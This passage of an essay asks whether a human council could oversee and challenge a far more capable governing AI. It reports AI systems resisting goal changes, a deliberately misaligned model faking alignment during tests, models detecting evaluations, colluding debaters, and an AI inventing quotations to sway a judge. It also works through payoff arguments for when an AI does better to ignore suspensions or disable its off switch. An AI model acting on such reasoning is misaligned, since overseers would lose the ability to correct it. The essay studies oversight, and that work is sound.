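A council would need to know how quickly its ability declines as the AI improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having AI models of different strengths play four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. They expressed the capability gap in Elo points, a rating system from chess. With a gap of *D* points, the weaker side's chance of winning is

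1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

At 400 points this is 1/11, or about 9%. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with a public ranking in which people compare models' answers, then fitted separate ratings for how well each model oversees and how well it evades oversight. Some games favour the overseer, so the success rates below are not all 9%.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success at a 400-point gap |
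|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct answer after two AIs have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group before it eliminates the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a fault that another AI has deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would score 50% in Debate, while random play almost never succeeds in the other three games, so Debate's far higher score is not evidence that oversight worked much better there. At this gap, then, oversight had nearly stopped working in all four games, and success rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger.

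These figures already include help from a chain of overseers. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Smaller steps make each check easier but require more checks, all of which must succeed. If each of three checks succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that more steps help when ability improves overseers faster than it improves evaders. When the game strongly favours the evader, a single step works best, but it still usually fails.

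The games are a rough guide at best. The researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and an AI with its own reasons to deceive may act differently. The overseers were also AIs rather than people. The table is more useful for showing how much success depends on the task than for predicting how often a real council would succeed.

Two newer papers look at why some weak judges benefit from debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies AIs that learn from the verdicts of an AI judge. *Reward hacking* means learning to get favorable verdicts without solving the problem. The experimenters weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible answers to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge gained more from extra rounds of debate, but it was much less reliable to begin with. The paper also describes a critic that easily swayed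 the judge by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that its opponent had misread the question. A council could catch an invented quotation with a simple text search, so even basic checking tools might help it a lot.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the gap between the critic and the judge as the important one. As Carro and colleagues summarise its results, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, not merely good at arguing. The paper also cites earlier work in which larger models gave answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. If both abilities grow together, a council would do best with critics about as capable as the governing AI.

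### AI advisers for the council

The council could use its own AI advisers to provide that criticism. It would then have to decide how far to trust them, but this may be an easier problem. A member who cannot say whether a 300-page plan is sound may be able to check an adviser's specific claim that page 140 leaves out the wells. Advisers help most when they can trace a disagreement to something people can measure. If the disagreement still depends on complicated reasoning, the council will have the same trouble judging the advisers that it had judging the governing AI.

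Experiments with AI judges show how such advisers might perform. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Another AI may persuade an AI adviser to abandon the right answer, even if the adviser started out better informed than the council.

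Several copies of one adviser offer little extra protection. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed some copies to begin with a true belief and others with a false one. When the panel had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels free to disagree, a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Enlarging the panels from three copies to seven did not reliably improve their accuracy.

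Panels of different models did better. In groups of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. A lone model was more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. The researchers had also given these models different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

An invented example shows why the number of advisers matters less than how different they are. Suppose 30% of the governing AI's errors come from faulty data that every adviser also uses, so no adviser can notice them. Each adviser independently has a 60% chance of spotting any other error. One adviser would miss 58% of all errors, three would miss 34% and seven would miss 30%. Adding a hundred more would barely help, because they would all still miss the errors caused by the shared data, but a single gauge in the hill village could reveal some of those errors.

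The basin could reduce shared errors by choosing advisers from different companies and giving them data that the governing AI did not collect. It would still have to guard against cooperation between the systems. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. The basin could test its advisers by planting known errors in practice plans and seeing which advisers report them, although an adviser that recognised the test could behave well only while it lasted.

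### Systems that react to inspection

In his second paper, Rost examines that last difficulty in existing institutions. He rates six arrangements against the six tests from his earlier work, on a scale from strong to failing. He also identifies six reasons overseers may be unable to see what they need, and asks whether disclosing more information would help.

| Form of opacity | Cause | Example | Would disclosure help? |
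|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company keeps its method secret | Sentencing software in US courts | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much to review | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised by the US regulator, the FDA | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal terms into technical ones | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | There is nothing physical to inspect | Proposals to copy nuclear inspections for AI | No |
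| Adversarial | The system detects tests and changes its behaviour | Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | The overseen organisation sets and judges its own rules | AI companies' voluntary commitments | No |

Adversarial opacity is the most serious kind of opacity for a council. Rost cites research in which advanced models recognised evaluations with nearly 80% accuracy, and he argues that even full access to a model may not show how it will behave after the test. In his earlier paper, Rost warned that a far more capable AI would understand its overseers much better than they understood it. The experiments on debate largely avoid this problem because the researchers assign each AI a role and know the right answer.

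Some of the arrangements suggest ways for a judge to rely less on understanding the system. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the engineers who built them. The FDA can approve in advance the kinds of change a company may make to an AI device, so that any other change triggers a new review. Similarly, the limit suggested earlier on changes in the reservoir's level would help the council know when to look, but the council would still have to decide what to conclude. Rost adds that a capable AI might learn to exploit limits set in advance, for instance by causing harm while staying within them.

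In Rost's ratings, legitimacy and people's ability to contest power tended to come under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system, which depended more on the overseer's legal powers. Rost suggests this is because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. The ratings should be treated with caution, though, because he alone chose and rated the cases. The most capable systems in his sample also had some of the weakest rules, so he could not separate the effect of capability from that of poor institutional design.

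### From known answers to political decisions

In the debate experiments, researchers could count errors because each question had a known answer. A gauge will likewise eventually show whether a forecast about the wells was right. But nobody can check before the demolition whether the basin will be better off in 40 years, and the question of what the villages should give up has no known answer to check against, even later.

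Political decisions also offer more than two options. A debate between demolishing the dam and keeping it might never mention strengthening it. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were simple in structure and required no long chains of reasoning, and that no outside experts had verified the answers. A real council would have some advantages over their judges, such as weeks to study a case and engineers to question, but it would also face a much larger capability gap.

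Another difference is that the AIs in these experiments argued for false answers half the time, while a governing AI might rarely be wrong. The table below illustrates this by applying the accuracy figures from Carro and colleagues to 10,000 hypothetical decisions, of which 100 are bad. It assumes that judges recognise bad decisions and good ones equally well.

| Who judges | Bad decisions contested | Good decisions contested | Share of objections that are right |
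|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 50 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| One person after a debate | 58 | 4,197 | 1.4% |
| A group vote weighted by confidence | 65 | 3,437 | 1.9% |
| Only very confident people | 21 | 683 | 2.9% |

Even the very confident people would raise dozens of false alarms for every error they caught, so an objection would be a reason to check a plan again rather than to stop it. People who knew the AI was usually right would probably object less often, but the experiment with GPT-4 suggests they might then miss more of its mistakes.

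For questions of value, researchers need a measure other than accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues studied real political opinions, but they could measure only how far people moved, not whether they moved for good reasons. To test whether a council was judging the dispute or only the skill of the systems arguing it, the basin could have two AIs argue about the villages' losses before one panel, then swap sides before a similar panel. If both panels favoured the same side, the arguments or the members' own values probably decided the matter. If both favoured the same AI, the members were responding mainly to the speaker. Nobody would need to know the right answer to run this test.

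## Why a more capable AI would respect the powers

A council that correctly identifies a bad plan still needs the AI to answer its objections or delay the plan. British ministers generally obey court orders, and a Dutch employer that loses in the Enterprise Chamber can expect other authorities to enforce the ruling. But nobody can assume that an AI able to ignore a ruling will obey it, or that anyone could enforce it. The AI might comply because it values the arrangement, because it is uncertain what people want, because people or other AIs can penalize it for refusing, or because it gains from being trusted.

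### An AI that values the arrangement

A corrigible AI, one that accepts correction even when it could resist, would presumably also honour a month's suspension. But almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats an example from its co-author, the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it has been switched off.

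A suspension threatens an AI's goal much less than a shutdown does. If the basin AI waits 30 days, it can still pursue its plan afterward. The challenge powers therefore give an AI less reason to resist than control does, but still some.

It is hard to build acceptance of shutdown into an AI's goals. In 2015, Soares and colleagues looked for an addition to the goals that would make an AI accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an AI that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an AI has no reason to stop people from using the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working.

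Rost describes three ways a far more capable AI might accept limits it could overcome, and objects to each. The AI might value accepting them, but researchers have not yet solved the problem of giving an AI the right values. Its design might make the limits impossible to get around however capable it became, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for an AI at that level. Or it might be unable to get around them, which contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people.

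The first objection may be weaker for the challenge powers than for control. To honour a suspension, an AI needs only a fairly narrow disposition to wait when the council invokes the rule, not all of people's values, and researchers can at least observe whether it waits. But good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee the same behaviour later. The disposition would also have to be strong enough that the basin AI would wait even if it valued human lives and predicted that 20 people would die because of the delay.

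### The off-switch game

Uncertainty could give an AI a reason to defer even if it placed no value on deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a simple game. A robot is considering an action and does not know how much a person would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person.

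Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always recognises a bad action, waiting for the person's decision is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore does better by asking, even though it is 90% confident that the action is good.

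If the person misjudges either kind of action with probability ε, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10(1 − ε) − 0.1 × 50ε = 9 − 14ε.

This is more than 4 as long as ε is below 5/14 (about 0.36). The table gives the same calculation for robots whose proposals are bad less often.

| Chance that the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the person's error rate is below |
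|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 9 − 14ε | 36% |
| 0.01 | 9.4 | 9.9 − 10.4ε | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | 9.94 | 9.99 − 10.04ε | 0.5% |

As the AI improves, it can stop deferring to people even if they judge as well as before. These limits are hard to meet. In the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, individual judges erred too often to meet even the limit in the first row, and groups that weighted votes by confidence would barely meet it. Those judges were answering different questions, so the comparison is rough.

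Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deferring can be a mistake. Their example is a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. A governing AI could conclude, for the same reasons, that it should not defer to a council.

"The Off-Switch Game" assumes that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake, which is a more favourable view of human judgment than a fixed ε. The chance that a person allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a more error-prone person. If β is 10 in the first invented case, the person allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one less than 1% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.5, well above 4. But this assumes that people notice the worst plans most reliably, which may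 not hold if the AI has already fixed the faults that a council tends to notice.

Other researchers have relaxed the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops this model of human error, and Freedman and Gleave found in 2022 that the main results hold only if asking has no downside. In the last row of the table, even a perfect judge improves the outcome by only 0.05, so the robot should act alone if asking makes the outcome worse by more than that.

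Designers cannot solve the problem just by making the AI less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI with too little confidence becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has. The basin AI chooses among thousands of gate settings every day, and if it doubted them all, it would bring every one to the council.

"The Off-Switch Game" also points out that, in its model, the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about what the person wants. If the AI had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The basin AI could learn a lot about residents' wishes from surveys or their behavior. Its uncertainty should therefore last longest on questions that residents have not yet settled among themselves, such as how much the villages should give up, because there is not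 yet an answer for it to find.

### Why a delay is easier to respect than a veto

The person in the off-switch game can veto one action, so a mistaken veto loses all of that action's benefit. A mistaken suspension does much less harm, which changes what a well-meaning AI should do.

The invented council described earlier objects to 60% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, and good plans are worth +10 and bad ones −50. If a plan is bad with probability *q* and every objection stops the plan, honouring objections prevents an average loss of 0.6 × 50*q* and gives up an average gain of 0.1 × 10(1 − *q*). The AI does better by honouring them only if *q* is above 1/31, or about 3.2%.

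Now suppose that an objection only suspends the plan. Each suspension causes a loss of 0.2, whether or not the objection is right. If the plan has a fault, there is a 50% chance that someone finds and corrects it in time. Honouring objections therefore prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 0.6 × 50*q*, or 15*q*. This is more than the average loss from suspensions when *q* is above about 0.13%, or one plan in 750.

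An AI that is wrong once in 100 plans would therefore have reason to ignore this council's veto but respect its suspensions. This is a strong argument for the middle range of powers, because the smaller power remains worth respecting across a wider capability gap than the larger one. But an AI that is wrong only once in 10,000 plans would have reason to ignore both powers, and one that does not share people's aims would not count the prevented losses at all.

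### When the AI and the council know different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, an assistant has code that would delete files for a user. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

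| User's version | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user can't tell which type of code it has. She agrees to run the code on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2 on average, and refuses on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average. The average result across all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

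The user and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. When asked, the user can then infer that the code is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, where it would crash her computer. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore has the assistant act without asking half the time, even though it shares the user's goals exactly and she reasons perfectly.

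Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. A very capable AI with sensors throughout the basin would move towards the second case.

In the file example, if the assistant could say "legacy" or "modern" before the user decided, the average would rise to 2. An AI that can pass on everything it has observed can leave every decision to the person. But if the person can tell the AI everything she knows, the AI doesn't need to ask permission. If the villagers reported every well and every wish to the basin AI, its plans would improve, but it would also have one less reason to wait for them.

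A governing AI could tell a council only a small part of what it knew. Garber and colleagues show that an AI that can communicate only a little may defer less than one that can't communicate at all. Educating the person can also make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user knows only the first digit of her version number. Once she knows the full number, the assistant does best to run one of the two types of code without asking, and the average result improves from 1 to 4/3. So if the basin council hired experts, the AI might consult it less often even though the decisions got better.

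These are small examples, and Garber and colleagues do not know how often similar cases arise in practice. They also assume that human feedback takes no time or effort, that the AI and the human interact only once, and that both have exactly the same goals. Still, the results mean that an AI's failure to ask does not prove it has bad intentions, and that more transparency will not always make an AI defer more.

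The examples count only the results of each decision. Residents may also want the AI to ask them, whatever it then does. Suppose they value being asked at 1, on the scale where a good action is worth 10. In the last row of the earlier table, waiting would then be better as long as residents erred less than about 10% of the time, instead of 0.5%. But the AI would have to give that wish the same weight that residents do, so this reason to defer again depends on the AI's values.

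### Making defiance costly

If the AI's aims differ from people's, people need a way to make ignoring them a bad choice for the AI. Rost's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within 16 days and resigned at once. Rost argues that the arrangement worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited, his community expected him to return his power, and keeping it would have harmed him politically. He thinks a far more capable AI would undermine all three conditions.

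People can keep control of some necessary steps, as the engineer does by holding the explosives for the dam. That makes defiance difficult as long as the AI can't replace the engineer or win them over. Other AIs could also make defiance harder. The system that runs the electricity grid, for example, might refuse power for work on a suspended project. But that system would need its own reason to respect the council's rights, so its compliance would also have to be explained.

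Punishment may not deter an AI that expects the worst whatever it does. Salib and Goldstein make this point in *AI Rights for Human Safety* about current law, which treats an AI as property that its owner may delete or retrain at will. They model the result as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking the other, although both would gain if neither attacked. They count as an attack anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including an ordinary shutdown.

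| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A side that attacks receives 5,000 instead of 3,000 if its opponent is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if its opponent attacks. Both sides therefore attack and receive 1,000 each, although each would have received 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. The figures are invented, but the argument depends only on their order.

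One remedy would be to give AIs basic protections, such as a right against deletion. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer from humans to AIs. Humans who go on exploiting AIs might give up 1,500 of their payoff of 5,000. The remaining 3,500 is still more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. The AIs would obey, because they would get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by fighting. But if the humans' payoff from exploiting AIs were 3,999, no transfer would work, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave humans with less than 3,000. Humans could also withdraw the protections later, and AIs would know it.

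Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. For example, an AI could invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack would be. Each side risks only one small deal at a time, so neither has to trust the other with its survival.

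This calculation leaves out discounting, which means counting later gains for less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each side values the next exchange at a fraction δ of the present one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. When δ is 0.99, even endless trade is worth only 300. Trade would be more likely to be worth over 5,000 if exchanges were frequent or became more valuable over time.

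### When people have little to withhold

The bargain also requires people to have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true after AIs surpass people at every task. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because doing the work itself would use chips that it valued more for other purposes. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, because people need energy too and the AI could do the same work with less. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would do little good once people had no comparative advantage left. They also exclude AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, and such AIs might need nothing from people.

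The article is about rights for AIs, and it gives only indirect support to human powers over a governing AI. As long as trade is valuable to an AI, it has a reason not to risk decades of trade over one delayed dam. Residents could also make the powers a condition of trade, for instance by supplying land and labour only if the AI honours the council's suspensions.

Taken alone, however, the challenge powers resemble the basic protections that Salib and Goldstein consider unreliable. A suspension burdens the AI for people's benefit, just as a protection burdens humans for the AI's benefit. The stronger side can stop accepting that burden once it no longer fears the weaker side or needs anything from it. So when people have little left to withhold, the argument gives the AI no reason to honour a suspension.

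One possible reply, which goes beyond the article, is that several AIs that traded with one another might need courts to enforce their contracts. An AI that defied a court's suspension would then weaken the institution that protected its property. People could benefit from a legal system that the AIs maintained for themselves, but only if the same courts served both people and AIs, and the AIs might prefer to build separate ones.

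Their model does suggest one advantage of limited powers over control. AIs in the model attack partly because they expect humans to shut them down or retrain them. An AI that faced only objections and delays would risk less by waiting. But people would give up the power to shut the AI down, which they would need if it turned out to have harmful aims.

### What trust is worth to the AI

Rost adds a possible fourth way for a capable AI to accept correction. It might reason for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern well. He leaves open whether this differs from valuing the limits in the first place. If the AI could govern equally well without anyone's trust, one that valued the limits would still accept them, while one that valued only the benefits of trust would stop.

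An example with invented figures shows when those benefits might be enough to make the AI comply. Suppose that residents' trust saves the basin AI 3 million a year, because they share information and dispute few of its plans. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that trust is worth 60 million today. The AI would honour a suspension that cost it 15 million. If a suspension cost 100 million, it would do better to ignore the council, even if it lost everyone's trust for good. If it had a 50% chance of ignoring a suspension unnoticed, its expected loss from doing so would fall to 30 million.

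Trust therefore protects people better in ordinary disputes than in the few where the AI has most at stake. It also gives an AI with harmful aims a reason to behave well until it no longer needs cooperation. After an AI had honoured suspensions for 20 years, residents might still be unable to tell whether it respected their powers or was waiting for a decision that mattered more to it.

The reward for looking trustworthy may give an AI more reason to honour a delay than to take an objection seriously. Anyone can see whether the dam is still standing, so an AI that wants to appear to honour a delay more or less has to honour it. But residents can't see whether the AI reconsidered its plan before answering an objection or only wrote a persuasive reply.

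### What present systems do

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tries to instil a willingness to accept correction. It asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down the model. Claude may voice disagreement through legitimate channels and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not resist correction through deception or sabotage.

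Anthropic asks Claude to accept human oversight because training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it, and people cannot yet reliably check. Anthropic explains this in the constitution in the hope that Claude will agree, but it also asks Claude to accept oversight even if the explanation doesn't convince it. Anthropic therefore tries to make this acceptance part of Claude's values. It also expects to allow more autonomy as trust grows, which gives Claude another reason to behave well.

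The roles are the reverse of those in the river basin, since Claude may object and humans make the final decision. An AI that accepted retraining would probably also accept a month's delay, which is a smaller imposition. But the constitution records what Anthropic wants from its models, not necessarily how they behave.

Models do not always accept correction in practice. Salib and Goldstein cite evaluations from 2024 in which AI systems resisted human attempts to change their goals. A suspension is a smaller demand on an AI than a change of goals, but it also requires the AI to stop pursuing something it is trying to achieve.

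In one experiment, Anthropic produced a misaligned version of Claude to see whether it would hide its unwanted goals during safety tests. The model decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed. This shows how a good record under observation could mislead a council, though it does not show that Anthropic's ordinary models behave this way, since Anthropic made this version misaligned on purpose.

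Another of their examples is CICERO, an AI that plays Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players form alliances. It plays better than the average skilled human, partly by drawing people into alliances that it then breaks. This happened only in a game, but it fits the worry that an AI might keep an agreement just until it would gain more by breaking it.

None of these systems governed anything, and resisting retraining in a test is different from defying a court that has suspended a decision. Salib and Goldstein also class the AI systems of that time as weak enough for people to control reliably, so how those systems behaved is only indirect evidence about an AI that people could not stop.

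## Whether such powers make AI authority legitimate

Suppose the basin AI answers every objection, waits out every suspension and governs well. The villagers could still ask what gives it the right to decide what happens to their dam, and whether their powers over it help justify its position. Philip Pettit, David Estlund and Joseph Raz, writing with human rulers in mind, developed theories of freedom and authority that imply different answers.

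### A kind master

*Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) compares three accounts of what makes a choice free, using doors to stand for options. For Thomas Hobbes, a choice is free if the door the person wants to go through is open. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then become free just by learning to like prison, so he required every door to be open, including those the person does not want to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door at will. People who get through only because the doorkeeper lets them are still subject to the doorkeeper's will.

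This is the *domination* that Rost's test of non-domination rules out. Someone who dominates others can interfere in their choices "with impunity and at will" (Pettit, quoted in *Digital Domination*, 2025). A servant is therefore unfree even if their master never gives an unwelcome order.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this idea to superintelligent AI and compares people living under a friendly one to the pets of kind owners. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2025) replies that such domination "might not be so bad". Pettit accepts that there are values besides freedom, though he thinks this kind of freedom is enough to guide a just state. Someone could therefore agree that the basin AI would dominate people and still accept it in return for protection from floods.

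### Citizens as editors

*Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (Pettit, 2002) describes citizens as both authors and editors of what their government does. They act as authors when they use elections to look for policies that serve the common interest, and as editors when they challenge policies that serve only a faction. Pettit does not think people must write every law themselves to be free.

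A newspaper's editors influence it in three ways. They can change or reject an article, and writers who expect this adjust their work beforehand. The editors also share responsibility for the articles they leave alone, because they could have stopped them.

A human council might act as editor for an AI that drafts all the plans, but only if it can reject them. Editors control the articles they leave unchanged only because they could have rejected them. If the AI always answers objections but could ignore them, the council is more like readers who write letters to a newspaper. Even if the AI acts on every good objection, it decides which ones are good. By Pettit's standard, it dominates the council even if it has never ignored an objection.

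Pettit sets conditions for editing by argument. People must share some ideas about which reasons count in public decisions, the government must make its reasons clear, and people must trust that an impartial forum will hear their challenges. A challenger also needs some prospect of success. The basin AI could publish its reasons, but if it also judged the objections, the forum would not be impartial. Pettit gives the power to edit to individuals and small groups, so the hill village should not need a majority of the council to get a hearing.

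His test is harder to apply if the AI's training makes it honour every suspension. A doorkeeper who is too kind to shut the door still dominates people, but one who cannot move the door does not. The AI's training resembles kindness because it works through what the AI wants, but it also resembles an immovable door because people imposed it on the AI. The comparison with an immovable door is more convincing if people can check that the training still works and repair it if it does not. But people who could do that would already have considerable control over the AI.

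An editor also needs a consistent view. Pettit uses a voting puzzle to show how a group can contradict itself even when each member is consistent. The table applies the puzzle to invented votes about the dam.

| Member | Is the dam unsafe? | If it is unsafe, must it come down? | Must it come down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

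Pettit objects to government by frequent referendum because it can produce inconsistent decisions, and nobody can argue with a ruler whose decisions are inconsistent. If a council's votes conflicted in this way, the AI could choose which vote to follow and claim the council's support either way. The council could avoid this by reconsidering its votes or agreeing in advance which question takes priority.

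Pettit accepts that every law will disappoint someone. The losers pass his "tough-luck test" if they can see the result as bad luck rather than the work of a will hostile or indifferent to them. He argues that they can if they have an equal share in controlling those who decide. Villagers who lost a fair vote about the dam might pass this test. If the AI made the choice alone, they would have to trust its goodwill.

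### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The argument that the AI should rule because it knows best is an example of the expert/boss fallacy described earlier. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) illustrates the fallacy with medicine. A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other justification.

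Estlund thinks expertise alone cannot justify ruling people, because reasonable people may doubt who the experts are. He holds that a justification must be acceptable to every point of view except those disqualified by a flaw, such as being crazy or vicious. Racists who want to rule other races therefore cannot defeat a justification by rejecting it, but an atheist can reject a law that rests only on Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true.

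Estlund defended this view in a 2006 Cato Unbound debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Caplan argued that "because I know best" is a better reason for being in charge than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that a test of general acceptability came close to assuming that democracy was right. In his own contribution, Estlund warned that well-educated people might share other traits that distort their moral judgement, including some that nobody has yet thought to check for.

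An AI might pass Estlund's test more easily than a panel of economists, because trusting its flood forecasts doesn't rank some citizens above others, as giving economists extra votes does. After years of accurate forecasts, perhaps few reasonable people would doubt them. But reasonable people could still doubt the AI's judgement about what the villages should give up, and its training might have given it distorting traits that nobody has noticed.

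Estlund does not think fairness is enough either; a procedure must also be better than chance at producing good decisions. Choosing laws by tossing a coin would treat everyone equally, since no one would have any influence, but people would have little reason to feel bound by the result. His model is a jury trial. A jailer who privately thinks a prisoner innocent may not release him, because a careful trial has moral force even when the jury is wrong. In the same way, a citizen may owe an unjustly high tax if her objections "were aired and answered", even if the answers were inadequate.

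A formal objection can therefore have moral value even when it fails. But Estlund's taxpayer lives in a working democracy. If the AI drafted the plan, answered the objection and made the final decision, the objector would get her answer from a ruler whose right to rule was still in question.

Estlund also separates *authority*, the moral power to give people a duty to obey, from *legitimacy*, which makes it permissible to issue and enforce commands. If the basin AI had legitimacy without authority, it could permissibly send in the demolition crews, but the villagers would have no duty to obey an order to leave.

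### Authority as a service

Raz's theory is more favourable to AI authority. Under his *service conception*, as Rost describes it, an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Suppose a farmer wants to save both her crop and her water. If her own irrigation schedule fails three years in ten and the AI's fails one year in ten, she does better by following the AI, even if she cannot understand how it made its schedule.

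This justification has to be made separately for each person and subject. The AI might have authority over one farmer's irrigation but not over a better-informed neighbour's, and authority over irrigation would not give it authority over the dam. Raz also made an exception for matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. Whether to give up a village could be one of these matters.

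*Authority and Expertise* gives reasons to doubt that expertise can justify power over a whole political community. If people find it as hard to work out what an expert's directives require as to weigh the reasons themselves, the directives don't help them. In a society with many different outlooks, people may also have reason to follow different experts, so no expert would have authority over everyone. An AI could probably solve the first problem by giving clear instructions, but the second would remain if only some people had good reason to trust it.

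People also need to know whether the service is any good. Rost points out that the AI would change the conditions by which people judge it, so they could not easily tell how the basin would have done without it. Central banks also change the conditions by which they are judged, and people still manage to assess them. But a far more capable AI could also anticipate and shape the measures people use. The council could partly protect itself by choosing the measures and having someone else collect the data.

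### What each theory implies for the powers

The table applies the three theories to powers over a governing AI.

| | Advice and objection | Delay | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit | People remain dominated if the AI can disregard them | Reduces domination if others enforce it and an impartial body can then reject the plan | Gives people control, but one group's veto may dominate everyone else |
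| Estlund | A fair hearing helps justify a decision, even to those who lose | Gives people time to make their case and get an answer | Not every objector needs one, because a fair procedure can bind people who lose |
| Raz | Useful if it tells the AI what reasons people have | Justified if checking the AI does more good than holding up its decisions does harm | Justified if people judge the matter better or should decide it themselves |

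Raz's theory might let the AI choose routine gate settings without any challenge as long as its record was good, while Pettit's would still require a way to contest them. Pettit's theory supports a binding check on the demolition because the AI could otherwise impose its will on the villages. Raz's also supports one if the future of a village is something people should decide for themselves.

### The case for control or a ban

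Some people think no set of smaller powers could make living under such an AI acceptable. On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system, and offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. That agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent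 system. A governing AI would almost certainly be illegal under this definition, whatever powers a council held over it.

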